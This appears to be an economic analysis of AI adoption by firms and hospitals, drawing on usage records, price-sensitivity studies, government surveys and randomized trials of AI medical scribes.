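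Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers some evidence on whether the model or the product around it matters more. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used a five-point scale to rate how much Claude decided for itself. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Opus, then Anthropic's strongest widely used class of model, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and 10 percent of the other conversations.

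When Anthropic compared only sessions on Sonnet, its mid-range model, a difference of 0.26 points remained. It concluded that the product was probably more important than the model. For example, a typical conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session took one prompt. People choose the product to suit the job, so some of the difference may reflect how much they already wanted to delegate. A company may also need a fairly reliable model before it can offer an agent that works from a single prompt.

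### How much price matters

If better models lead, business customers should be willing to pay for them. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from its application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to Claude and charges by the token. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined one million API transcripts from August 2025. Customers used Claude most for the tasks that cost most. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but accounted for 44 percent of use. Office and administrative tasks came second, at about 10 percent.

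That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of price, because valuable tasks may need more text. Appel and colleagues therefore compared tasks within the same broad occupation and with similar patterns of collaboration between people and Claude. They found that tasks that cost 1 percent more had 0.29 percent less use, but they call the analysis preliminary.

The estimate doesn't show that businesses don't care about price. Appel and colleagues compare the cost of different tasks at Anthropic's prices, and note that this differs from studying how Claude's use responds to competitors' prices. The data don't include companies that found Claude too expensive and went elsewhere.

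In the March 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people chose Opus more often for tasks normally done by higher-paid workers. For every extra $10 in those workers' hourly wage, Opus's share of use rose by 2.8 percentage points among API customers and by 1.5 points among users of the Claude.ai website. Among API customers, a task normally done by someone earning $70 an hour would therefore go to Opus about 11 percentage points more often than one done by someone earning $30.

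The newest edition, from June, found that conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the lowest-paid third. The pattern is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. These findings suggest that customers spend more where the work is worth more, but they do not measure what customers would do if prices changed.

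Two studies of other markets differ widely on how strongly use responds to price. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models from competing companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure and estimated short-run price elasticities just above one. With an elasticity of one, a small price cut raises use by about the same percentage and leaves total spending roughly unchanged.

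| Study | Effect of a 10% lower price on use | Implied effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | about 3% more | about 7% less |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | 0.5–0.7% more | about 9% less |
| Demirer and colleagues | slightly over 10% more | roughly unchanged |

The low estimates probably understate how much customers care about price. More expensive models are often better, so a comparison across models or tasks mixes two effects: high prices deter customers, and higher quality attracts them. Short-run elasticities are meant to measure how customers respond when the price itself changes. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues is therefore closer to what people usually mean by price sensitivity, and it suggests that customers do care about price.

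Many of the figures cited so far come from companies that profit when people use more AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models, and Cursor and OpenRouter sell access to them. Their usage records are probably accurate, but the companies choose which measures to publish, and tokens per user is a measure that makes companies selling tokens look good.

### Most work on cheaper models

Critics of the better-models view object that most business work does not run on the best models. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest model* (2026) describes companies that choose the cheapest model good enough for each task. Some use model routing, in which software sends each request to a suitable model, such as a cheap one for a summary or a strong one for a complicated analysis. Although the price per token has fallen sharply, companies' AI bills have tripled because agents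 use so many more tokens, and some companies now cap what employees may spend.

Developers often route tasks to models by hand. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 73 percent of developers matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 41 percent used different models for different stages, such as planning and implementation. Only 9 percent said cost and usage limits did not affect them. Routing may be less common among firms in general. Demirer and colleagues found that more firms had begun to use several models but most still concentrated their use on one, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation.

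The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculated in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (short for "state of the art") that about 84 percent of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's most popular models went to those scoring more than 10 percent below the best model available that week. In one week of August 2026, six models handled about 80 percent of the tokens. Their average score, weighted by use, was 77 percent of the best model's on an index of test results by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

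As Tunguz notes, OpenRouter's rankings leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as many users of the strongest models do. Token share also understates spending on expensive models. If 16 percent of tokens cost $5 per million and the rest cost $0.50, the expensive tokens would account for about two-thirds of the money. A model that scores 77 percent as high on a set of tests may also complete fewer than 77 percent as many long jobs, because small differences in success at each step compound.

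A cheap model can also cost more overall when a person has to check its work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports figures from Cursor showing that an agent request cost nearly ten times as much on Opus 4.7 as on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. Developers accepted more of the expensive models' work. Suppose a cheap request costs $1 and succeeds 60 percent of the time, an expensive one costs $10 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, and reviewing each result takes $20 of a developer's time. If failed requests are repeated until one succeeds, an accepted result costs $35 with the cheap model and about $33 with the expensive one. If an automatic test replaces the developer's review, the costs are about $1.70 and $11.

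This gives companies good reason to use cheap models for much routine work and expensive ones where skilled people must judge the result. The objection shows that most AI use doesn't require the latest model, but the latest models may still be responsible for growth.

### Whether yesterday's frontier becomes today's cheap model

Supporters of the better-models view reply that the frontier still leads, with a delay, because today's cheap model does what only the best model could do a short time ago. Tunguz's figures allow a rough test. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 37 points in November 2025 to 63 in August 2026. The six popular models, at 77 percent of the August score, would average about 48 points, well above November's best score but below the 56 points that the best model had reached by late May. On this measure, the models that OpenRouter's customers used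 most in August were between three and nine months behind the best.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later article on the same market by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, found that the price of a given level of measured intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. It also found that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, as quoted in asator's German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* ("LLMs are getting radically cheaper"). Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret the rise as a sign that firms upgraded as prices fell.

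This supports the idea of a delayed frontier, but the median would also rise if firms left their old tasks on old models and added large amounts of coding on new ones. To show that the frontier leads with a delay, a researcher would need to follow particular tasks and find that organizations began them on an expensive model, or could not do them at all, and later moved them to a cheap one. One example of a routine task that had to wait for better models is reading technicians' parts requests, for which the construction services company needed generative AI. Invoice reading and appointment booking may be different because older software could do them in part.

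New releases seem to bring in new use, and not only when the models are expensive. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenRouter by the economist Andrey Fradkin, found that customers adopted new models quickly but for different reasons. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market without taking customers from other models. Aubakirova and colleagues likewise found that use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, jumped at the time of major releases and that the increases lasted beyond the first weeks. However, OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and a hospital or bank that must test and approve each model would probably react much more slowly.

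The delayed-frontier reply also has trouble explaining why cheap models are not more popular. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, according to the later article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, quotes the 2025 version's finding that open-weight models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent. If only test scores and price mattered, many more customers should have switched. Test scores may miss differences in reliability that matter on long jobs, which would support the better-models view. Or customers may stay with a supplier they trust and have already connected to their systems, in which case organizations would have to change before a cheap, capable model could spread.

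## What surveys and usage records show

Most of the records described so far come from companies that had already bought an AI product, so they can't show how many organizations use AI. Surveys can, because they also reach firms that haven't bought one.

### How the Census Bureau counts

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) samples about 1.2 million American businesses of every size that have employees, excluding farms. The bureau sends the survey to part of the sample every two weeks, and each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau added a supplement that asked firms which of 15 business functions used AI, what tasks workers used it for, and why non-users didn't use it.

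About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, a response rate of roughly 10 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the working paper on the results, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one function. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, a higher share because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used it.

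With so many replies, the sampling error in the 18 percent figure is only a fraction of a point. The bigger concern is that nine in ten businesses didn't answer. If 12 percent of those businesses used AI, the true rate would be about 13 percent, and if 25 percent did, it would be about 24 percent. Statisticians can reweight replies to correct for known differences such as firm size, but not for owners who ignore the survey because AI doesn't interest them.

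Surveys of executives give much higher numbers than the Census survey. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from its own survey that 78 percent of American workers had an employer that used AI. Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18 to 32 percent, so weighting explains fairly little of the gap. Besides differences between the samples, Allen suggests other causes. Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, about one in ten say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, and senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms do.

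The Census figures probably miss some use by workers too. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41 percent of the American workforce said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work. In the Census supplement, firms that reported any use of AI in workers' tasks employed 41 percent of workers. If the surveys covered the same people, both numbers could be right only if every worker in those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The population survey also covers some people the Census survey leaves out, such as government employees, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The trade publication TechInformed points out that a representative of each firm answered the Census questions about workers' tasks and may not know which workers use chatbots.

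### What the change of wording revealed

According to Allen, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025 under the old wording, which covered only production. That implies a rate of about 9.6 percent that September. By December, a month after the bureau widened the question, the rate was about 18 percent. Three more months at the earlier pace would have added about one point, so the new wording probably accounts for about seven points of the increase. If so, roughly two in five American firms that now count as AI users use it only outside production.

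The jump was proportionally much larger in manufacturing than in professional services. The rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising 7.5 points from about 5 to 12 percent, while in professional services it rose 10.6 points, from about 23 to 33 percent. A likely reason is that consultancies sell documents, so a consultant who drafts a client's report with AI is using it in production. The old question therefore already covered much of a consultancy's office work but little of a manufacturer's.

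The new question picked up uses such as advertising and planning as well as payroll and filing, so they don't all support the routine-use view. The supplement's breakdown by function gives some idea of the mix.

### Sales ahead of finance

Among firms that used AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports the lowest use in distribution, production and sourcing. Finance and human resources were also on the bureau's list but outside the top three, so at most 41 percent of AI-using firms used it in each. That is no more than about 7 percent of all American firms, compared with about 9 percent for sales and marketing.

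This doesn't fit well with the expectation that the back office will lead adoption. Challapally and colleagues found some early successes in sourcing, which means buying from suppliers. Information technology counts as a back-office department, but it may use AI mostly for programming and technical support rather than paperwork.

The bureau counts every firm equally, though, which favors sales in the ranking. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. A four-person roofing company has to find customers, but it probably has no personnel department, and an outside accountant may do its books. If the accountant uses AI to process the roofer's receipts, the survey records that as the accountant's use. The roofer may also not recognize an automatic feature in accounting software as AI. A ranking limited to firms with 250 or more employees, which have all these departments,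 would be a fairer test of whether the back office leads.

The size of the typical firm also matters for interpreting the paper's finding that 57 percent of AI-using firms had AI in three functions or fewer. Three functions would leave out most departments in a large company but might cover nearly everything a four-person company does.

The bureau's findings on tasks support the routine-use view more strongly. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent used it for writing or editing, 50 percent to search for information or technical help, and 47 percent to analyze documents. These are ordinary office tasks found in every department, including sales. Not all of them are routine administration, since "writing" includes both late-payment reminders and advertising campaigns.

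Firms mostly describe AI as helping with tasks rather than taking them over. Two-thirds said they used it solely to augment workers' tasks, and of those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. This fits poorly with the claim that routine use drives AI's spread, because that claim is about AI taking work over. At the start of 2026, someone in the typical American firm using AI drafted or looked things up with a chatbot, which is less built into the firm's work than the invoice system at the trailer company that Pereira and colleagues describe.

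### Britain's faster growth

British surveys show a similar level of adoption but a much faster recent rise. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), published in October, is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April. According to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026), the share using AI had doubled from 16 to 32 percent in a year. Real estate ranked second among sectors, at 45 percent.

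The doubling is far too large to be sampling error in surveys of about 3,500 businesses. Adoption also grew well beyond what firms had planned. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that worked on the previous year's survey, reports that in early 2025 only 5 percent of businesses planned to adopt AI in the near future, while 80 percent neither used it nor planned to. If all the firms planning to adopt AI had done so, and no others had, adoption would have reached about 21 percent. Around a third of the firms using AI in 2026 had therefore reported no plans to adopt it a year earlier.

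American firms predicted their AI use more accurately. At the beginning of 2025, around 9 percent told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June. But the old American question was about using AI in production, which firms presumably plan. Office use can begin without a plan, when an employee opens a chatbot in a browser or a supplier adds an AI feature to software the firm already has.

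A longer-running survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 12 percent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2023 and 35 percent in 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average adopter used 1.6 AI tools, up from 1.4 three years earlier.

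A hundred such businesses would have had about 17 AI tools between them in 2023 and 56 in 2026. If no other firms had adopted AI and the original 12 had moved from 1.4 tools each to 1.6, the total would have been 19. Nearly all the growth in the number of tools in Britain therefore came from new adopters. But the number of tools is a crude measure of depth, because a firm that began with a chatbot for a few emails and now uses the same chatbot in every department still has one tool.

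The ONS also asked how AI affected particular jobs. About half of the businesses that used AI image processing reported effects on administrative or clerical roles, plausibly because much image processing in offices consists of reading scanned forms and receipts. If so, this is the most direct sign of routine administrative use in the British figures, but it covers only firms with that kind of AI, which may be a small share of all users.

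Executives in the United States, Britain and elsewhere report more AI use than these surveys find. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives mentioned text generation most often, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Executives and Census respondents report very different rates of AI use, but writing is the most common use in both groups.

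### What federal agencies use AI for

Surveys that count the firms using AI can't show what each application is for. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the AI was used for. American federal agencies publish a more detailed inventory of their AI uses. It lists 3,611 applications, and Castellacci classed 72 percent of them as aiming at efficiency.

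That is weaker support for the routine-use view than it seems, because Castellacci defines efficiency broadly. His definition covers automation and cost cutting, but also better internal decisions, including risk scoring, diagnostics and forecasting. His other two categories are applications that serve outside users and those that speed up research. A program that files incoming letters therefore counts as an efficiency application, and so might one that helps a doctor interpret a scan or an investigator choose a suspect. The 72 percent includes health and law enforcement systems, where an error could do far more harm than a misfiled letter.

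The definition also leaves out some routine work. For example, a chatbot that books appointments for the public would fall outside the efficiency category because it serves outside users. The 72 percent could therefore overstate or understate administrative use, but it does show that most federal applications support the agencies' own work.

The contrast with the Census ranking arises partly because agencies have little to sell. A company's sales department may account for much of its AI use, and an agency has no close equivalent, so internal work makes up more of the agency's total. The inventory also counts each application once, whether ten people use it or a hundred thousand. A large agency might have 30 small document tools and one general chatbot that handles more work than all of them combined.

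### How routine the tasks are

Researchers can also examine how repetitive the tasks that people bring to AI are. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, used Anthropic's published data on four million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had matched to tasks in O*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Agarwal and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score about 3,500 of these tasks from 1 to 10 on 35 characteristics. Five of the characteristics made up a routineness score, including how often workers repeat the task in the same way and how predictable the result is.

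Routine tasks drew slightly less use. A task's share of conversations had a rank correlation of –0.13 with its repetitiveness and about the same with the predictability of its results. The strongest positive correlation, 0.17, was with the need to generate ideas. All of these correlations are weak. Repetitiveness, for example, accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in how the tasks rank by use.

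Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups. The percentages they report for average use per task would add up to many times 100 percent, but the numbers make sense as hundredths of a percent. On that reading, the group with the most complex and least routine tasks contained 60 percent of the tasks and received about 70 percent of the conversations. The most standardized group contained 11 percent of the tasks and received about 4 percent. A few very popular tasks produced much of this difference, since 5 percent of all tasks accounted for 59 percent of use.

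These results count against a simple version of the routine-use claim, in which people hand AI their dullest work first. They are much weaker evidence about organizations, because the data come from people typing to a chatbot. A firm that wants to process 6,000 invoices a month with AI would connect its software to a model, and that work doesn't appear in chat records. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that older automation may have already taken over many of the standardized tasks. The scoring is also somewhat circular, because one of the five measures of routineness is how easily the task could be automated.

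### Inside the firms that pay for ChatGPT

The ChatGPT Enterprise records that Chatterji and colleagues studied come from organizations and include each user's job title where the employer supplied one. American public companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise account tend to be larger than those without one, with a median of 2,934 employees and about $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million.

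Chatterji and colleagues also added up companies' past spending on selling, general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in how a company is organized. Companies that had accumulated more of it per employee were more likely to adopt the product. Co-invention theory predicts this, since such companies should find it easier to fit a new technology to their work. But when Chatterji and colleagues left out technology companies and other sectors that spend heavily on research, the estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant.

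Six months after the average firm adopted ChatGPT, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of its weekly users and executives about 9 percent. Finance and accounting staff made up about 5 percent, as did marketing and communications staff, and sales staff made up about 4 percent. Finance ranks much higher here than the Census ranking would suggest. In a company of several thousand people, the finance department is large enough to have its own users. The figures don't show whether finance staff were more likely than sales staff to use ChatGPT, because Chatterji and colleagues don't know how many people worked in each department, and many users had no usable job title.

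Chatterji and colleagues used software to classify 8.7 million ChatGPT messages from 973 organizations. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text, and nearly half did technical digital work. The mix of messages was much the same across industries and across kinds of job.

Within a firm, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user, while managers and executives sent fewer. This is consistent with AI spreading through everyday drafting and looking things up in every department at once. The pattern is closer to the routine-use view than to the better-models view, but it doesn't fit the back-office version of the routine-use view, because no single department dominates.

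### Breadth and depth

If better models drive the spread of AI through organizations, depth of use should grow faster than breadth. The available measures count different things at different times, and some support opposite conclusions.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| American firms that use AI (Census) | December 2025 to May 2026 | Between 17% and 20% throughout |
| American workers who use generative AI at work | November 2024 to November 2025 | 31% to 41% |
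| Share of those workers who use it daily | November 2024 to November 2025 | 29% to 29% |
| British firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 2023 to 2026 | 12% to 35% |
| AI tools per British firm that uses AI | 2023 to 2026 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise output tokens, all customers | June 2025 to March 2026 | 7 times as many |
| ChatGPT Enterprise output tokens, customers since June 2025 or earlier | June 2025 to March 2026 | Almost 4 times as many |

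The Census rate reached 19.8 percent in the period ending 3 May 2026, and over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The national rate moves slowly partly because most firms are very small. The U.S. Census Bureau found that use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By May, 37 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI.

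Over a partly overlapping period, from June 2025 to March 2026, the amount of text that OpenAI's business customers generated with ChatGPT grew about sevenfold. About half of the growth came from firms that were already customers in June, which generated nearly four times as much text in March as in June. Firms that joined later accounted for the rest.

The fourfold rise does not cleanly separate breadth from depth, because it counts the whole firm's output. A company that gave ChatGPT to 100 people in June and 300 in March would produce three times as much text even if use per person stayed the same. Economists studying firms would call that an increase in depth, although it comes from broader use within the company.

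The number of tokens can also grow without any change in habits, if newer models write longer answers. Measures based on people's time show much less growth in depth of use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of American workers who used generative AI every day rose from about 9 to 12 percent in a year, but the share who used it at all rose just as fast, so daily users remained about 29 percent of all users. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The typical user probably uses AI more than executives do, since Chatterji and colleagues found that executives send fewer messages than their coworkers.

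These figures could all be explained by use deepening very quickly among a minority of workers in a minority of large firms, while most people who take up AI use it lightly. They could also be explained by people spending about as much time with AI as before but getting much more text from it. Either explanation could fit the better-models view, since better models can do more in the same hour. The OpenAI figures are harder to explain by routine use, because a firm's paperwork doesn't quadruple in nine months. However, a firm that starts by using AI for a tenth of its paperwork could quadruple that use before it runs out of paperwork.

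The timing of growth is the most useful evidence for choosing between the claims. Chatterji and colleagues grouped customers by the quarter in which they adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, starting in early 2024, and found that output accelerated in every group in early 2026. If growth came mainly from each firm's own work to connect its systems and train its staff, firms that started two years apart should not speed up together. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affecting customers broadly caused the acceleration. Agents did not cause it, since ordinary ChatGPT produced nearly all of the text in this period, and Codex produced most of business customers' tokens only later.

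A better model could explain why output rose in every group at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, and in Cursor's records, too, complex requests grew mostly in February and March. But OpenAI could also have changed the product or its usage limits for every customer at the same time, and employers everywhere may have set new targets for AI use at the start of the year. Longer answers from the new model would also raise every group's output at once, even if workers asked the same questions as before. Message counts for the same groups of firms would help rule out that last possibility, because a longer answer still counts as one message.

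## Hospitals: billing, scheduling, clinical notes and triage

Hospitals use AI to prepare bills and book appointments, and also to predict which patients will get worse. The American Hospital Association asks about both kinds of use in a yearly, federally funded survey of hospital computing. The answers allow a more direct test of the routine-use view than the Census ranking does, because almost every hospital has patients, bills and a booking office.

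### What predictive AI does in American hospitals

The most detailed survey questions are about predictive AI. This software uses statistics or machine learning to sort people or score a risk, such as the chance that someone will miss an appointment or soon return to hospital. Many of these programs are older and simpler than chatbots. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI that worked with their electronic health record software, which stores patients' files. That was up from 66 percent in 2023. About half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. The table shows the share of hospitals with predictive AI that used it for each purpose.

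| Purpose | 2023 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% | +9 |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% | +16 |
| Billing | 36% | 61% | +25 |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% | +2 |
| Monitoring health | 34% | 33% | –1 |

The most common uses were clinical, but administrative uses grew fastest. This is partly because a use that starts at 92 percent has almost no room to grow. Treatment recommendations are a fairer comparison with billing. They started higher than billing and still had plenty of room, but they rose by 2 points while billing rose by 25. Among all hospitals, including those without predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from about 24 to 43 percent in a year.

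The growth rates fit the routine-use view, but the ranking of uses fits it less well. On that view, consequential uses should spread slowly, yet the most widespread use of predictive AI is forecasting how sick inpatients will become. This is partly because hospitals have had decades to adopt risk scores, and partly because the scores are only advisory and staff still decide what to do. Wide use isn't evidence that the scores work well, since Epic's sepsis tool, which belongs to this category, missed two-thirds of cases. The spread of risk scores doesn't support the better-models view either, because about 60 percent of hospitals already used them in mid-2023 and the technique doesn't depend on language models.

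### The records supplier

The company that supplies a hospital's electronic records system has a large influence on whether the hospital uses AI. In 2024, 90 percent of hospitals with the market-leading system used predictive AI, compared with 50 percent of those with other systems. Membership in a larger hospital group may explain part of this gap, since large groups may be more likely to buy the leading system. Among hospitals that belong to a larger group, 86 percent used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals.

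Hospitals seem to have got scheduling tools mostly with their records software. Among hospitals that had AI from their records supplier, the share using it for scheduling rose by 19 points in a year, compared with 6 points among hospitals that got all their AI from other firms or their own programmers. The share using AI for billing was higher in the second group, where it rose by 60 points to 73 percent, compared with 58 percent in the first.

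The 60-point rise probably overstates how many separate decisions were made. Only about 320 hospitals in the 2024 sample got all their AI elsewhere, and if a company that runs 40 hospitals buys one billing tool, the survey records 40 adoptions. Still, many hospitals found another supplier for billing AI, which suggests that organizations don't always wait for an existing supplier to add it.

Generative AI arrived in hospitals slightly later. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals used it within their records system in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. By 2026 its leading use was writing clinical notes. The research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed executives at 120 American health systems, and 68 percent of the systems had adopted AI for note-taking (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals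 Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). In a separate survey of hospital finance leaders, 37 percent of health systems used generative AI in billing and collection.

### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

After each visit, a doctor has to write a note that records what the patient reported, what the examination found and what happens next. An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes how doctors use DAX Copilot, a Microsoft product. The doctor asks everyone in the room for consent, starts recording in the medical records app on a phone, and continues the visit. When the doctor stops the recording, the software drafts some or all sections of the note, usually in less than a minute. The doctor then reviews the draft.

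Singapore General Hospital built its own scribe, Note Buddy, which drafts notes from recorded consultations. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, speech-recognition software first transcribes the recording. The system labels each word with its speaker and language, since a consultation in Singapore may switch between English, Mandarin and Malay. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, then summarizes the transcript as a consultation note. The hospital did not train the model further to handle these mixed-language conversations.

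Suppose a patient says his knee began to hurt on Tuesday, corrects himself to Monday, and mentions that his wife takes a blood thinner. A dictation program would type what the doctor said about this. An AI scribe has to work out that the pain began on Monday and that the patient isn't the one taking the blood thinner. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, warns that a scribe can leave out details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up. Evidence about older speech-recognition systems therefore doesn't apply directly to scribes.

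### What the randomized trials found

Researchers have published three randomized trials of AI scribes since late 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to DAX, a rival product called Nabla or their usual way of writing notes for two months from November 2024. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All of them received a scribe made by Abridge, but in three waves, so those still waiting served as the comparison group.

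In the third trial, at Duke University, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*) gave 160 clinicians two products one after the other, in random order. No group went without a scribe, so the trial is good evidence about which product was better but weak evidence about whether scribes help.

| Trial | Time spent on notes | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% less per note than usual care | Scores about 7% better than usual care |
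| UCLA, DAX | 1.7% less, not significant | Scores about 7% better than usual care |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | About 20 minutes less a day | Share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% |
| Duke, product B against A | About 3 minutes less a day with B | Scores improved with both, with no meaningful difference |

The time saved at UCLA is small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut 41 seconds from a note that had taken them four and a half minutes, while physicians without a scribe cut 18 seconds. The scribe therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or about 8 minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes.

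Much of the difference from the Wisconsin result may come from how often doctors used the scribe. The UCLA physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits, while the typical Wisconsin clinician used Abridge for about 71 percent of notes. If the whole UCLA saving came from the visits where doctors used Nabla, they saved about 78 seconds on each one. At 20 such visits a day, that would be 26 minutes, not far from Wisconsin's 20. This estimate is probably too high, because doctors would tend to use a scribe where they expected it to help most.

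A larger, non-randomized study points the same way. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five American institutions. Scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a drop of about 10 percent. The drop was three times as large among clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits, but only 32 percent of users did so.

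Burnout improved more than the time saved would suggest, and Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-institution study, doubts that such modest savings fully explain the improvement. The Wisconsin team interviewed ten participants, who described paying more attention to patients and having a lighter mental load. But every clinician knew whether they had a scribe, and burnout scores were self-reported, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a tool they had volunteered to try. Scribes made no clear difference to evening work in the five-institution study, and in Wisconsin an apparent reduction was no longer statistically significant once Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations.

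Pooled results remain uncertain. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that statistically combined 14 studies, most of low quality, and found a moderate reduction in documentation workload. Another meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, estimates a smaller reduction in documentation time, but its margin of error is so wide that scribes might increase that time.

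The trials provide less evidence about safety. UCLA physicians reported that their drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. The scribes drafted notes for roughly 15,000 visits with no serious event, but the true rate could still be up to about one in 5,000. At that rate, the 208,447 notes that the Wisconsin system has since produced with its scribe would include about 40 serious events.

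Mistakes are also hard to spot. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) describes the danger that doctors will miss errors that later lead to harm or lawsuits. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the doctor has to remember what the patient said, whereas an invented symptom appears in the note, where the doctor may question it.

### Whether scribes raise the bill

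American doctors bill for a visit partly according to its complexity, and the note has to justify the level billed, so a fuller note can support a higher charge for the same visit. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. According to UCSF, adopters billed 5.8 percent more "relative value units", which Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, uses to measure doctors' work. They also saw 2.8 percent more patients. Roughly half of the increase in units therefore came from extra visits, and the other half from billing about 3 percent more units per visit.

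Estimates of the revenue gained from AI scribes vary a lot. The five-institution study puts the revenue from extra visits at $167 a month per clinician. The UCSF estimate, $3,044 a year or about $254 a month, also includes higher billing per visit, but values it at Medicare's rates. One health system gained $1,004 a month per provider, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, which may explain some of the gap. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and hospitals all admit in private that scribes raise the level of billing.

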